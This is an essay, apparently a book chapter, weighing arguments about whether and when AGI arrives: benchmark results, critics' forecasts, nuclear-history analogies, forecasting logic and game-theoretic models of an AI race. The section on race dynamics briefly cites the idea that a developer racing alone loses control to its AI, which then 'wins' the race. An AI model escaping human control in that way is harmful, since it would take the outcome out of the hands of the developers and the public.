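Most current AI systems are built around large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn from an enormous amount of writing to predict the next piece of text and then practice on particular tasks. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Voss, 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

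The respondents were judging only one route to AGI, which was scaling. A researcher could give that answer and still expect high-level machine intelligence by 2047, the combined forecast in the survey by Grace and colleagues. Besides scaling, companies have since changed how they train models and what software they put around them. The respondents may be right about scaling, and AGI may still arrive soon.

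The psychologist Gary Marcus has criticized neural networks for decades because they do badly on cases unlike those in their training. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he describes a 1998 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could then repeat some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so nothing in the training had taught the networks that the last digit could be 1. Given 7 (111), such a network would tend to answer 6 (110), a mistake that a child who understood "repeat the number" would not make.

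François Chollet, a software engineer who designs tests of AI, draws a related distinction between having skills and being able to acquire them. A student who memorizes ten thousand exam answers has a great deal of skill but may be lost when the questions change. In the abstract of his talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, "has plateaued on true generalization". He blames the industry's enthusiasm for LLMs. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, a remark repeated in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026).

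Chollet's organization, ARC Prize, built a test of this ability called ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. When the test came out, every leading model scored below 1%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *Research & Development World*. In April 2026 ARC Prize published its data on human players in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, presenting the data as evidence that "We do not yet have AGI." Chollet had predicted in February that models would master the test in about a year.

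In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the organization's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The standard software carries over only the notes that the model chooses to keep from one request to the next. OpenAI's also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. With that software and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more trial and error than people even when it succeeded. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

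Critics disagree about which of Astra's two scores counts. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, and that the fair comparison with OpenAI's previous model is 62.7% against 7.8%. That is right for comparing models. But OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the previous model did about three times as well when it could keep its reasoning. Some of its earlier failures were therefore due to forgetting, and a person who lost her train of thought after every move would do badly too. The assembled system is also a machine, so its score shows that machines can learn unfamiliar games.

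People still learn the games for much less money. Astra's 99.9% run cost almost $19,000, while all 135 games would cost roughly $2,400 at the rate ARC Prize paid its human players, about $18 for each game they completed. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

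Marcus thought the result supported him. He has long argued that neural networks need to work with explicit symbols, as algebra and computer programs do. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he maintains that pure language models will not reach AGI without them. While playing, Astra invented a compact notation for where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. A forum post by gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus as calling it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds symbolic models of the world. The episode suggests that symbols help. But it also suggests that a system based on a language model can develop symbolic methods without engineers designing them for each task, since ARC Prize describes the notation as Astra's own.

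Marcus's forecasts have done less well. After the disappointing release of GPT-5, Marcus (2025) argued in *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking* that hopes of imminent superintelligence were collapsing, but within about a year AI had solved several famous mathematical problems. Scott Alexander had already observed in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later versions of GPT fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier ones. Marcus replied that better answers to particular questions do not show that the underlying problem has gone away. His complaint about reliability still has force. TNW reports that on one test of knowledge, Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92% but still poor.

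### The physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks that language models lack a *world model*, an internal picture of how things behave that lets an animal predict the effects of its actions. The newsletter *AGI Forecasting* sums up his position in early 2026 as being that AI does not have even "cat-level intelligence", since a cat can find its way around a house, remember what it found there and plan a jump.

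LeCun supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and by his estimate the eyes send the brain about two million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, receives 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The child has therefore taken in as much by sight alone as the model gets from a large share of all public writing. The comparison is suggestive, but most of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still acquire common sense.

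LeCun has also made predictions that failed. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year.

He also argued in 2023 that long answers are bound to go wrong. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer irretrievably wrong, an answer of *n* tokens avoids this with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, that is 37% for a thousand tokens and about 0.005% for ten thousand. The formula is correct, but it applies only if a model can never recover from a mistake. Current models often notice errors in their reasoning and go back to fix them, and OpenAI's model produced its disproof of the unit distance conjecture in a single attempt.

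LeCun's argument about physical skill is stronger. Proofs and grid games don't require a machine to fold laundry or calm a frightened patient, and robots cannot learn such things from text. According to Voss, Tim Dettmers, who studies the efficiency of AI hardware, argues that collecting enough data from the physical world is too expensive. High-level machine intelligence includes these skills because it covers every task, while a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks leaves most of them out.

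### Running out of data and cheap computing power

Language models have improved partly because companies trained them on more text, and the supply of human writing is limited. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would use them all between 2026 and 2032. A company that trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and multiplied the amount by 2.5 each year would reach that total in a little over three years.

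The supply of text does limit what a model can learn by reading. But a model can also practice on problems and keep whatever works, as AlphaGo did, which produces new training material wherever answers can be checked. A shortage of text should therefore hold AI back least in mathematics and programming.

Dettmers makes a similar argument about chips. By Voss's figures, one recent generation of Nvidia's chips tripled performance with 1.7 times the power, a gain of about 1.8 times per watt. The next generation offered 2.5 times the performance with another 1.7 times the power, a gain of only about 1.5 times per watt, and needed twice the chip area. In December 2025 Dettmers predicted that AI progress would stall by 2027. Hardware gains may well keep shrinking, but AI progress showed no sign of stalling in 2026. Chips are only one source of progress, and better algorithms can make up for slower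 improvement in hardware.

### No known way to build it

The computer scientist Cal Newport objects that people who fear superintelligence never explain how anyone would build it. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (fall 2025), he compared them to someone who lectures on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without showing that cloning one is feasible. When pressed, he wrote, they say that AI will design better AI, which only leaves the problem to a machine that does not exist. He added that the best coding models seemed to struggle to get much beyond basic demonstrations.

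It is fair to ask for a mechanism, and the argument for an intelligence explosion depends on returns that nobody has established. The remark about coding was soon out of date. In one set of ARC-AGI-3 runs, Astra wrote search algorithms, planners and small software libraries for individual games.

Newport has not changed his conclusion. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written after the summer of 2026, he writes that superintelligent machines may not be possible at all and that "We have no idea how to create such machines". If they are possible, he thinks they are many key innovations away and that larger language models will not be nearly enough.

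A commenter on Newport's earlier essay, who signs as Steven and calls himself an LLM-skeptical safety researcher, agrees with Newport about language models but rejects the rest of his argument. Steven argues that human brains run on some set of algorithms, which faster hardware could run at superhuman speed. He also argues that if language models reach a limit, researchers will look for something else, and that twenty years is long enough to develop several new approaches. He notes that some prominent LLM skeptics, including Chollet and LeCun, consider superintelligence within that time plausible or even likely.

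### Which objections would be permanent

Only the arguments of Lucas and of Landgrebe and Smith, if sound, would show that computers can never reach the human level, and both have gaps that their defenders have not closed. Penrose's version of Lucas's argument, as Chalmers noted, would still allow machines that use the same physics as the brain to reach it. Dreyfus's original argument rules out only systems that run on hand-written rules, which the leading companies no longer rely on. If the proof by van Rooij and colleagues were repaired, it could show that machines will not be able to imitate people in the foreseeable future, but they could still surpass people by other means.

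The objections about language models, data and chips are all reasons to expect a delay. If they are correct, the length of the delay depends on how soon somebody finds a better method, which none of the critics can know.

Results from 2026 answer several of these objections. Systems built on language models can learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, write their own software tools for a new task, and follow a chain of reasoning to a new theorem. They have not shown that they can learn as efficiently as people or reliably recognize what they do not know. The largest remaining gap is in skilled physical work, and success at mathematics is weak evidence of how soon that gap will close.

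## Why believing or disbelieving does not make it so

Turing also considered an objection based on how people would feel about thinking machines, rather than on what machines can do. He called it the "Heads in the Sand" objection. People who hold it fear what would follow if machines could think, so they say, "Let us hope and believe that they cannot do so." Turing wrote that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it affected most of those who considered the subject. They like to think that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and if humans are *necessarily* superior, nothing can ever take their place. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than other people do.

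Turing did not think the argument substantial enough to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate," he wrote, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

The phrase "hope and believe" is mistaken because hoping for something requires only thinking it would be good, while believing it requires a reason to think it is true. An *appeal to consequences* treats how welcome or terrible something would be as evidence of whether it is so. A patient's dread of a biopsy result has no effect on what is in the tissue. People who look forward to superintelligence can make the same mistake, for instance by arguing that it must be coming because it would cure cancer.

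The consequences of an event can affect whether it happens, if people foresee them and act. A town builds a levee because a flood would be disastrous, and the levee makes a flood less likely. Similarly, someone may argue that governments will ban superintelligence because it would be so dangerous. That argument is a prediction about governments, which may be wrong, rather than an appeal to consequences.

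### What the speaker has to gain

Someone who makes an *argument from motive* rejects a claim because the person making it would gain if others believed it. On September 23, 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Intelligence Age*, "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days", and added that it might take longer. TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion at the time. Investors will pay more for a share of a company that may soon build superintelligence, so Altman had a reason to make this claim whether or not it was true.

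His motive lowers the weight of his word, and a calculation shows what that means. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that superintelligence will arrive within 3,000 days. She then hears someone predict that it will. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(he predicts it | it is coming) / P(he predicts it | it is not coming).

A reader starts out thinking a prediction has a 20% chance of being true. A disinterested expert might make the prediction 90% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Hearing it from him triples her odds, from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, which is a probability of 43%. A chief executive who is raising money might make it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Hearing it from him multiplies her odds by only 9/8, which brings her to 22%. If he would make the prediction whether or not it is true, she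 stays at 20%. His motive gives her no reason to go lower, because that would require him to be more likely to make the prediction when it is false than when it is true.

Altman's stake in his forecast is a reason to discount his word, but a listener can still examine the reasons he gave, among them that deep learning works and improves predictably as companies put more resources into it. Turing suspected that the theological objection to thinking machines was popular because it flattered people, but he still answered it in theological terms. A company that announces a proof of a famous conjecture also stands to gain from it, but Lean checks the proof in the same way whoever submits it.

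Skeptics have motives too. A researcher who has lost funding to people working on language models has a reason to say language models will fail.

A better complaint about Altman's sentence is that it is hard to test. Two thousand days after its publication is March 2030, and five thousand days after is June 2038. He also wrote "possible" and allowed for a longer wait, so little that happens before 2040 could show that he was wrong.

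### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

On September 11, 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that transforming atoms was a very poor and inefficient way to produce energy, and that anyone who looked to it for a source of power "was talking moonshine". *Splitting the atom before the atom had been split* (Cartwright, 2024) quotes the next day's report of the speech in *The Times*. By another account, Rutherford thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for commercial use.

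Rutherford had good grounds for his view of existing methods. In 1932 two physicists at his laboratory, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, had fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei. Each split released more energy than the proton had carried, but nearly all the protons missed. If a hit returns 50 times the energy of one proton, and one proton in a hundred million hits a nucleus, the experimenters get back one two-millionth of the energy in the beam. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, therefore calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context. Europhysics News (2011) says that he was right about a single reaction, and that only a chain reaction changes that conclusion.

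Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany that spring, read about the speech in London. He later recalled that he was waiting for a traffic light when he thought of a way around the problem. According to the BBC's *A Point of View*, Szilard told two versions of the story, so it may have happened in September or October. He wanted to find an element whose nucleus splits when it absorbs one neutron and then emits two. The nucleus does not repel neutrons as it repels protons, because neutrons have no electric charge. Each split would therefore supply neutrons for the next ones. Starting from one neutron, 80 doublings produce about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium.

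In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain one, or whether any would. He had read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), which describes a war with atomic bombs, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because physicists had published the wrong mass for helium. He then wanted to test all 92 elements and thought £2,000 would be enough. The chemist Chaim Weizmann tried to raise the money and failed.

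In 1934, Enrico Fermi was bombarding uranium with neutrons in Rome. Some of the nuclei split, but Fermi thought he was producing new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in print that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large fragments, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. In late 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, among the products. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium had split.

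People's beliefs had no effect on how atomic nuclei behaved. Uranium split in Fermi's laboratory for years while almost nobody suspected it, and beryllium could not sustain a chain reaction even though Szilard hoped it would.

Szilard's belief did affect what people did. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, recounts how the physicist Isidor Rabi took the idea of a chain reaction to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if "we may die of it", and Fermi reconsidered. Rabi was right to treat the danger as a reason to act on a 10% chance, even though it did not make a chain reaction any more likely.

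Szilard then drafted a letter, dated August 2, 1939, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build extremely powerful bombs, and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. According to *The atomic bomb* (2026), Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, which in October allocated $6,000 for uranium and graphite. On December 2, 1942, a reactor that Fermi and Szilard had worked on in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, and in July 1945 the United States tested an atomic bomb.

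Nobody can say exactly how much Szilard changed the date. Once the discovery of fission was public, physicists in several countries saw what it might lead to, so someone would probably have built a reactor without him, perhaps some years later. The date might also have been earlier if Szilard had raised his £2,000 in 1934, because a search through all the elements would have reached uranium, and someone might have recognized fission well before the war.

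Rutherford may not have believed what he told the public. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* reports that by the 1930s he knew a plentiful supply of neutrons would release atomic energy quickly, but he knew of no such supply. During the First World War, he had said he was not eager for anyone to learn how to speed up the release while nations still fought wars. The historian John Jenkin, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, argues that Rutherford's later denials were a deliberate policy to delay a terrible weapon. The simpler explanation is that he doubted the idea because he knew of no source of neutrons. If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's motive was the opposite of Altman's, because he wanted the technology to sound further away than he thought it was. In that case his remark also backfired, because it set Szilard thinking.

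### Doubt shortly before the event

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses such cases to argue that experts often think a technology is decades away shortly before it arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi told Rabi there was a 10% chance that uranium could sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one.

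Yudkowsky argues that an expert who says "fifty years" often means only that she cannot see how to do it, which may be true fifty years before the event or two years before. He does not claim that such an expert is usually wrong. He also argues that progress depends on the people who know the most. A few months before the Chicago reactor started up, Fermi expected it to work, but a physicist outside the project might still have thought it was decades away.

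Examples like these cannot show how often experts make this mistake, because Yudkowsky chose cases in which the technology did arrive. Some technologies will also arrive surprisingly early even if every forecaster is right about the odds. Suppose that 25 inventions each have a 2% chance of arriving in any given year. The average wait for each is 50 years, so that is a good estimate for all of them. But each has about a 4% chance of arriving within two years (1 − 0.98² ≈ 0.04), so on average one of the 25 will. One commenter on the essay made the same point with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls until she gets a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before she rolls it.

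Experts have also expected technologies too soon, as Good did with the ultraintelligent machine. If experts doubt a technology about as often when it is fifty years away as when it is two years away, their doubt is little evidence for either date. This justifies a wide range of dates, which is close to Yudkowsky's own conclusion. He was equally unimpressed by people who said AGI was near, because he thought few people on either side had a model of how the field would progress.

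### How opinion counts as evidence

A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but nobody can make it rain by pushing the needle down. Changes in the atmosphere cause both the reading and the rain. Expert opinion can work in the same way when something connects it to the facts. In the notation for causal independence, where T is the arrival date and B is what people believe, it is possible that

P(T | B) ≠ P(T), although P(T | do(B)) = P(T).

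Learning what the experts believe then changes a reasonable person's forecast, even though changing their beliefs would not change the date.

The weight an opinion deserves depends on the evidence behind it. Rutherford based his opinion of proton beams on experiments in his own laboratory, and it was correct. Those experiments were much weaker evidence about methods nobody had thought of, so his opinion about what people would ever be able to do deserved less weight. Similarly, an AI researcher knows a great deal about what current systems get wrong, but that knowledge is a weaker guide to what her field will invent in ten years.

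The people with the best information often have the most to gain. Engineers at a leading AI company know about unpublished results, and many of them own shares in the company. It would be a mistake to ignore what they say or to accept it on trust.

A long record of past forecasts helps with this problem. A single surprise proves little, because events that deserve a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Fermi's estimate might therefore have been reasonable even though the chain reaction worked. If someone has made a hundred forecasts of 10% and about ten of the events happened, a listener can take her "10%" literally, but if forty happened, the listener should treat it as closer to 40%. But when ten commentators take a date from the same essay, they provide little more evidence than the essay does.

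People can only build a track record by making predictions that can fail. Yudkowsky describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, one naming a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best Winograd score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months researchers had reached about 70%. This did not disprove the prediction, but made it look less safe. Predictions about AGI itself take much longer to check, and a group's forecast can change a lot in the meantime. AI researchers' combined forecast moved thirteen years earlier between two surveys a year apart.

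### The idle argument

If there is already a fact about whether machines will outthink humans, it may seem that nothing people do can matter. Ancient philosophers knew this line of thought as the *idle argument*, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum website publishes in Latin and English. In full, it runs:

1. If it is fated that you will recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
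2. If it is fated that you will not recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is fated.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus, a Stoic philosopher of the third century BC, believed that fate governs everything, so he could not deny the third step. Instead, he rejected the words "whether or not". You may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor, in which case the call is part of what makes you recover. In Cicero's example, even if the wrestler Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, it does not follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent.

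Keith Seddon, a Stoic scholar quoted in Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will*, objects that if the recovery was fated, so was the call to the doctor, and asks in what sense the patient was free to make it. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) also defends a later version of the idle argument as an objection to the Stoics. These objections are difficulties for people who think earlier causes fix every event, but they do not show that the patient would have recovered without the doctor.

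Cicero's own answer does not rely on fate. If Cato comes to the Senate tomorrow, the sentence "Cato will come into the Senate" is true today, and it is as unchangeable as "Cato has come" will be afterward. But Cato comes for his own reasons, not because the sentence is true. If he were going to stay home, the sentence would be false today. People who call future truths unchangeable are, in Cicero's words, "not asserting the necessity of fate but explaining the meaning of terms".

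The mistake is just as easy to make with probabilities. Suppose a patient has a 90% chance of recovering if she calls a doctor and a 30% chance if she does not, and her family is 95% sure she will call. The family should put her chance of recovery at 87% (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87). If she hears this figure, decides she will probably be fine, and does not call, her chance falls to 30%. The family's forecast was sound, but it assumed she would probably call.

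If machines outthink humans in 2040, then it is true now that they will, and anyone who doubts it today is mistaken. But it may be true only because thousands of people will go on building and paying for such machines, which they might not do if they believed or wanted something else. A forecast can even help cause what it predicts, as Moore's law did when chipmakers adopted it as a target. So although believing a forecast doesn't in itself make it true, beliefs can still affect the outcome by changing what people do. Altman's forecast in 2024 rested partly on the vast resources going into AI, and it would have been less plausible if investors had turned him down.

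## The claim that it will come whatever people want

If machines come to outthink humans only because people keep building them, people could in principle stop. Some who expect such machines reply that this possibility makes no practical difference, because if one company or country stopped, another would continue. This claim, called causal independence, depends as much on how people compete as on what machines can do.

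### Why some think nobody can stop it

In 1993 Vinge claimed that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". The Singularity is his word for the upheaval that follows the creation of superhuman intelligence. He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He therefore expected government bans, which Chalmers counts among the possible defeaters, to fail.

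Even if Vinge is right, a law could delay the machines, because the next country might need years longer to build them. His argument also depends on there being a "someone else" who is willing to continue the work. A government in deadly fear of superhuman machines has a reason to hold back as well as a reason to compete, and Vinge assumes the reason to compete is always stronger.

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) offers a more careful version, the *technological completion conjecture*, which is that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease". Funding affects which capabilities come first, but better instruments and wider knowledge eventually make even a neglected technology easy enough to develop with a tiny effort. For example, the first project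 to read a human genome took 13 years and about $3 billion. If governments had refused to pay for it, sequencing machines built to study bacteria and crops would probably have made the job cheap eventually.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though they could. A permanent ban on superintelligence while other research continued would therefore refute it. The conjecture also doesn't specify a date, since superintelligence could arrive in 2035 or in the year 5000 without contradicting it.

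Borretti (2026) objects in *On Inevitability* that people slide from "eventually" to "soon". Almost anything will happen over a long enough period, including human extinction, so he suggests giving a number of years when calling something inevitable. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable within a million years may still think people can prevent it for the next fifty years.

In a shorter article with the same title, Bostrom writes that in the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. Japan, for instance, strictly limited foreign contact from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. Bostrom adds that a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, would have no outside competitor, so he does not think competition has to defeat restraint forever. Japan's policy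 also lasted more than two hundred years, which would be a very long delay for AI.

Another argument comes from simultaneous invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on February 14, 1876. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, the world would still have had telephones at about the same time.

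This is good evidence that few inventions depend on one person, and it suggests persuading a few AI researchers to resign would achieve little. It is much weaker evidence that inventions do not depend on what people want. Bell and Gray worked in a country where telegraph companies would pay for a way to send more messages over a wire, and no law prohibited their work. A ban or a loss of interest would have affected both men.

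The boldest version of this claim comes from *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. An e/acc manifesto, quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely in his newsletter Obsolete, declares, "This engine cannot be stopped." The movement's 2022 statement of beliefs, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favors futures with more life and intelligence, because both capture usable energy and turn it into entropy. It treats markets as part of the same process and argues that regulators cannot steer such a complicated system because they never have enough information about it.

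Physics does not support this claim. A book on a shelf would release energy if it burned, but it can sit there for centuries if nobody lights it. The second law of thermodynamics allows the fire but does not determine when it will start, or whether damp will rot the book first. The slogan also conflicts with the movement's own aims. The *Notes* warn that too much regulation "slows down progress", and The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes accelerationists who worry that public fears could extinguish technology. They would have no reason to worry if nothing could stop it.

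### A race between two developers

Vinge's argument is strongest when two developers each fear that the other will get ahead. Suppose that A and B, which could be companies or countries, each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or hold back. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
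| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. They both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to hold back would not help unless someone could enforce it, because each side would gain by breaking it.

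Now suppose both believe that a developer who races alone will lose control of what it builds and end up with nothing. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) gives a reason to believe this. One side can win a conventional arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A races** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

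If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and 0 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable, since neither side gains by breaking it. If B races, A still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so mutual racing is stable too. A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. If A puts that probability at *q*, it gets 3*q* on average by holding back and 1 − *q* by racing, so it should hold back if *q* is more than 1/4.

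Both sides have to see the danger. If B still believes the first table, B will race, and A will race too if it knows this. A might also race if it wrongly thinks B doesn't see the danger.

It is odd that two racers do better in this table than one. If racing against a racer were also worth nothing, neither side would have any reason to race. A model in Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, avoids this oddity by making the danger a matter of probability. Building costs a player 1 unit. Someone who builds alone takes 10 units from the other player. If anybody builds, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which both players lose 10 instead. Someone who builds alone can then expect

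(1 − p) × 9 + p × (−11) = 9 − 20p,

while both players get 0 if neither builds. Building alone is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is below 45%. Against a rival who is building, a player can expect −1 − 10*p* by building and −10 by holding back, so building is better if *p* is below 90%. With a danger below 45%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, each player should do whatever the other does, and above 90% neither should ever build.

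Grace made these numbers up to show how the incentives can change, and the thresholds depend on them. She reports that the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 5% to 10%. That would seem to make this an ordinary arms race if a catastrophe is no worse than losing everything to a rival, as the model assumes. If *p* is 10%, a player who thinks a catastrophe is more than eight times as bad as that loss will not build if the rival holds back. That player will still build if the rival does, since in this model holding back does not make the rival's machine any safer.

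In real life, one developer's safety work might also make a rival's machine safer. In another of Grace's models, players divide their effort between speed and safety, and half the benefit of one player's safety work goes to the other. In one example, an unsafe machine has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts everything into speed. The best response is to put everything into safety and let the rival win, because this makes the rival's machine much safer. Grace does not trust the details of her models, but they show that having a competitor is not enough to make racing sensible.

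Restraint also gets harder as the number of developers grows. If each of two developers independently has a 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that both do is 81%. With ten developers, it is about 35%. Borretti counts only two companies at the frontier, both in the same city, and asks how something so centralized could be inevitable.

### Technologies that people have held back

Sam Altman told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible". Lovely quotes this line and rejects it, arguing that technology comes from deliberate human choices, which powerful forces influence but do not determine. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, adds that governments get an excuse for doing nothing from the belief that if one company does not build AGI, another will.

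People don't build everything they could build. Grace points out that people could build a machine that spreads caviar on roads, but nobody has, because nobody wants one. Her more important examples are valuable technologies that people have delayed out of caution or neglected. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people tend to think.

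Human cloning is the clearest case of lasting restraint. After Scottish researchers announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly in 1997, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. Nearly thirty years later, nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a person, although Chinese researchers announced cloned monkeys in 2018. The United States never passed a federal ban, so medical risk and public disgust probably explain much of the restraint. But there was also little to gain, because a clone is a baby with the genes of someone older and gives a country no advantage over its rivals.

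Germline editing, which makes heritable changes to an embryo's genes, has more to offer. Parents could use it to spare their children some inherited diseases, and Grace thinks it could make countries more competitive. Yet countries have barely pursued it, and they reached similar positions without an explicit agreement. The restraint has failed at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. A ban that works well enough for embryos might be far too weak for AI, because a single violation of a ban on superintelligence could affect everyone rather than a few children.

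Biological weapons show that a country may keep competing in secret after agreeing to stop. The United States gave up its offensive program in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and continued for almost twenty years. The treaty had no inspections that could have caught this. Most countries complied, but this was easier because germs are slow, unreliable weapons that can infect the side using them. Advanced AI has civilian uses as well as military ones, such as writing software and diagnosing patients.

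Nuclear power is a closer match in commercial value. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. The nuclear share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9%. Borretti exaggerates when he calls nuclear power "effectively illegal everywhere", since France gets most of its electricity from it and China has built dozens of reactors. High construction costs also caused some of the decline he attributes to regulation. And people restricted reactors after inventing them, which is different from preventing the invention. A country that closes its reactors can burn gas instead, but it may have no substitute for a machine that outthinks its rivals' scientists.

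Other delays ended once people set rules or changed their minds. In 1974 biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and most of the work resumed after a conference at Asilomar, California, the following year. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s. The ban probably did harm, but it lasted about three decades despite the value of a vaccine.

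Grace chose these examples because people had held back, so they cannot show how often restraint works. But they do refute the idea that people always develop a valuable technology as soon as they can. Bostrom's conjecture is about what people will eventually develop, so fifty years of restraint is poor evidence against it.

### Why AI may be harder to hold back

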